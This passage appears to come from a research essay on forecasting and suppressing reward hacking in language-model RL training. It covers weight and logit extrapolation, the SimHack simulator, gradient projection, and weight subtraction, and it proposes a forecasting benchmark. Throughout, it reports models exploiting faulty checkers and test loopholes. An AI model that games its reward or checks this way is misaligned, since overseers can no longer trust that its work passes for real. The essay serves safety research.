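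The 40-step lead somewhat overstates the warning time, because Beigi and colleagues picked the 35% threshold after seeing the run and the questions used loopholes they already knew about. They also report earlier signs in the model's internal activations, at steps 22, 43 and 96, but they found those signs using the checkpoint from step 200, which a developer at step 22 wouldn't have yet.

EleutherAI, a research group, extrapolated a measurement instead of the weights. The team trained GPT-OSS-20b by SFT on programs that exploited faulty checkers, then estimated how likely it was to use kinds of exploit missing from its training data. To make rare exploits easier to detect, they started the model's reasoning with text from a copy trained to exploit. The early estimates were often thousands of times too low, but their slope over the first three checkpoints separated all 6 cases in which exploits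 later exceeded 10% of answers from the 10 in which they didn't. The team acknowledges that this was much easier than forecasting a real RL run, because most of those 10 cases came from models that had never trained on exploits.

Another of its results is discouraging for logit extrapolation. The model's likelihood of writing sample exploits directly, without reasoning first, predicted no better than chance. Early exploits also seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, the model's reasoning didn't mention exploiting anything in 62.5% of exploits, compared with 16.7% at a later one. Amplifying an early update might therefore produce more accidental exploits without showing the deliberate exploitation that develops later.

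An early checkpoint can also look safe when the model has already learned most of its task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to write insecure code, some of which later misbehaved on unrelated prompts. On average, 93% of the task learning came before that misbehaviour was detectable. Amplifying the last apparently safe checkpoint would test whether the misbehaviour was absent or only too rare to detect. At large amplification ratios, where samples become incoherent, the method in *Diff Mining* (2026) may work better than sampling, since it studies logit differences on fixed text.

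### Simulating the behaviour instead

The most accurate forecasts of hacking so far don't extrapolate weights at all. Junwei Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, simulate how often a model will write correct programs, hacks and other failures on each training problem. Leaving out a smoothing term, the simulator updates each problem by

d(next step) = (1 + ηA)d + ηb

where d is how far training has shifted the log-odds of a hack against an ordinary failure, and η is the learning rate. A and b depend on which answers the simulated model happened to write in that step, including its answers to other problems. With A at zero and b constant, d would follow a straight line. When A is positive, the shift feeds on itself, so the simulator can reproduce a slow start and a sudden rise.

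They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would hack in half of its answers under each of eight training recipes. The median prediction was off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, because hacking began at very different times in repeated runs. The hack rate before training wasn't enough to predict the timing.

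SimHack needs earlier runs that used the same problems and loophole, so it can't predict a hack nobody has seen. It also forecasts only what a training recipe typically does, whereas weight extrapolation could in principle forecast the particular run in progress. That matters because repeated runs differ so much.

### Holding a run to its early direction

If reward hacking requires the weights to change direction during training, keeping them on a straight path might prevent it. Wenlong Deng and colleagues first train briefly on clean worked examples and find the leading output directions of that update. During RL, they replace each weight matrix's gradient G with UΛUᵀG, where U contains the chosen directions and Λ gives more weight to those in which the first update was larger. This removes any part of the gradient that lies outside those directions.

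After two passes over the data, ordinary RL and two other stabilising methods scored zero on a version of the test without the loophole. The projected runs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, close to their peaks. The run with one direction still hadn't fully hacked after 400 steps, while those with five or ten lasted about 200. The listed batch sizes imply that two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the good scores for five and ten directions come from just before those runs were at risk of fully hacking.

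A control that projected onto random directions would show whether the clean examples matter, or whether discarding most of the gradient is enough to slow hacking. Peak scores were slightly higher than with ordinary RL, which suggests the projection didn't simply prevent learning.

RELEX does something similar after the fact, because it keeps only the movement along a direction fitted to early checkpoints. If those checkpoints all come from before reward hacking starts, the extrapolated model might poorly predict a later hacking checkpoint but be a better model than that checkpoint. Someone could test this by fitting RELEX only to checkpoints from before hacking starts and extending the line past that point.

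However, keeping few directions can lower training reward. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained two models on an arithmetic game and, every ten steps, replaced the whole update with its enlarged rank-one part. Training reward was clearly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy differed only slightly. They call GRPO's extra training reward "implicit reward overfitting". A model can fit its training problems too closely even when the checker is sound, so this isn't evidence of hacking.

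They also extracted the rank-one part from finished models and enlarged it. This lowered the scores of four models trained only with RLVR by 3.8 to 4.5 points on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. Qwen2.5-7B-R1 fell from 77.4 to 73.2. The instruction-tuned model it apparently started from scored 78.3, so RL had barely changed the score, and the enlarged rank-one part must have done damage that the full update didn't. AlphaRL builds its forecasts the same way, so it could predict a loss of safety that would never occur in the real run.

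### Subtracting a fault

The best evidence for suppression comes from extrapolating between runs. Zheng and colleagues present their loose and strict rewards as a controlled case of reward hacking, in which the hack is a slow program that passes only small tests. Extrapolating from the loose run past the strict one left fewer slow programs than training on the strict reward alone.

To use the recipe on another fault, a developer needs two training runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ only in whether the reward tolerates the fault. The run with the tolerant reward has to produce the fault often enough for the weight difference between the runs to capture it. The strict reward is usually harder to get, because a developer who had a reliable check for the fault would probably already train with it. The recipe makes more sense when a strict check is too slow to run at every step,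 or exists for only some of the problems.

In the second case, the developer could measure the difference on those problems and subtract it from a larger run with the same starting checkpoint. Ilharco and colleagues used this kind of subtraction in *Editing models with task arithmetic*, but it is an open question whether it would remove a hack learned in a separate RL run.

A lower rate of the fault doesn't by itself make the result a success. In the programming experiment, wrong programs replaced slow ones and the solve rate hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues stress that even a carefully controlled direction can change more than one behaviour. Tests after steering should therefore cover the intended task, unrelated skills and formatting.

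Hacking can also return after it has been suppressed. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward without the loopholes, and hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while the PRIME score hardly moved. When they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, sustained hacking came back in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Weight subtraction might also suppress a hack without removing what the model has learned about it. Retraining the steered model on the flawed reward and timing how soon hacking returns would show whether subtraction had removed that learning or only suppressed the hack.

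### A test of forecasting

A proper test of forecasting would start with around ten runs with a known loophole and ten with it closed, using the same model, problems and random seeds. SimHack's LeetCode problems would suit this. SimHack's published dataset description lists answers and rewards but no saved weights, so the runs would have to be repeated with frequent 32-bit checkpoints. The original 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 each, so 20 similar runs would take about 550.

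For each run, the researchers would choose several cut-off steps before hacking was visible, for example while 10,000 sampled answers still contained no hacks. They would use only the checkpoints up to each cut-off to predict the model at fixed later steps, using weight extrapolation, logit extrapolation, RELEX, and NExt without its final training. They would have to set the ratios from the step numbers in advance, because choosing them afterwards to match the real hack rate would overstate the forecasts' accuracy.

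The researchers would then test each predicted model and the real checkpoint for the same step on the same held-out problems. They should compare the hack rate, the kind of exploit, which problems the model hacked, and the share of correct answers. Forecasts for the closed-loophole runs would reveal false alarms, but only if the researchers tested those models with the loophole open. Testing random weight changes of the same size would show whether any large change to the weights produces hacks.

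Extrapolation would also have to beat simpler forecasts, such as the PRIME questions, SimHack and a line fitted to the log-odds of hacking. It would be most valuable if it warned of hacking while all the simpler measurements still looked normal. The test should include both hacks that grow gradually and hacks that appear after a retreat, as in Wu and Tang's runs, because a method that predicts the first kind could easily miss the second.
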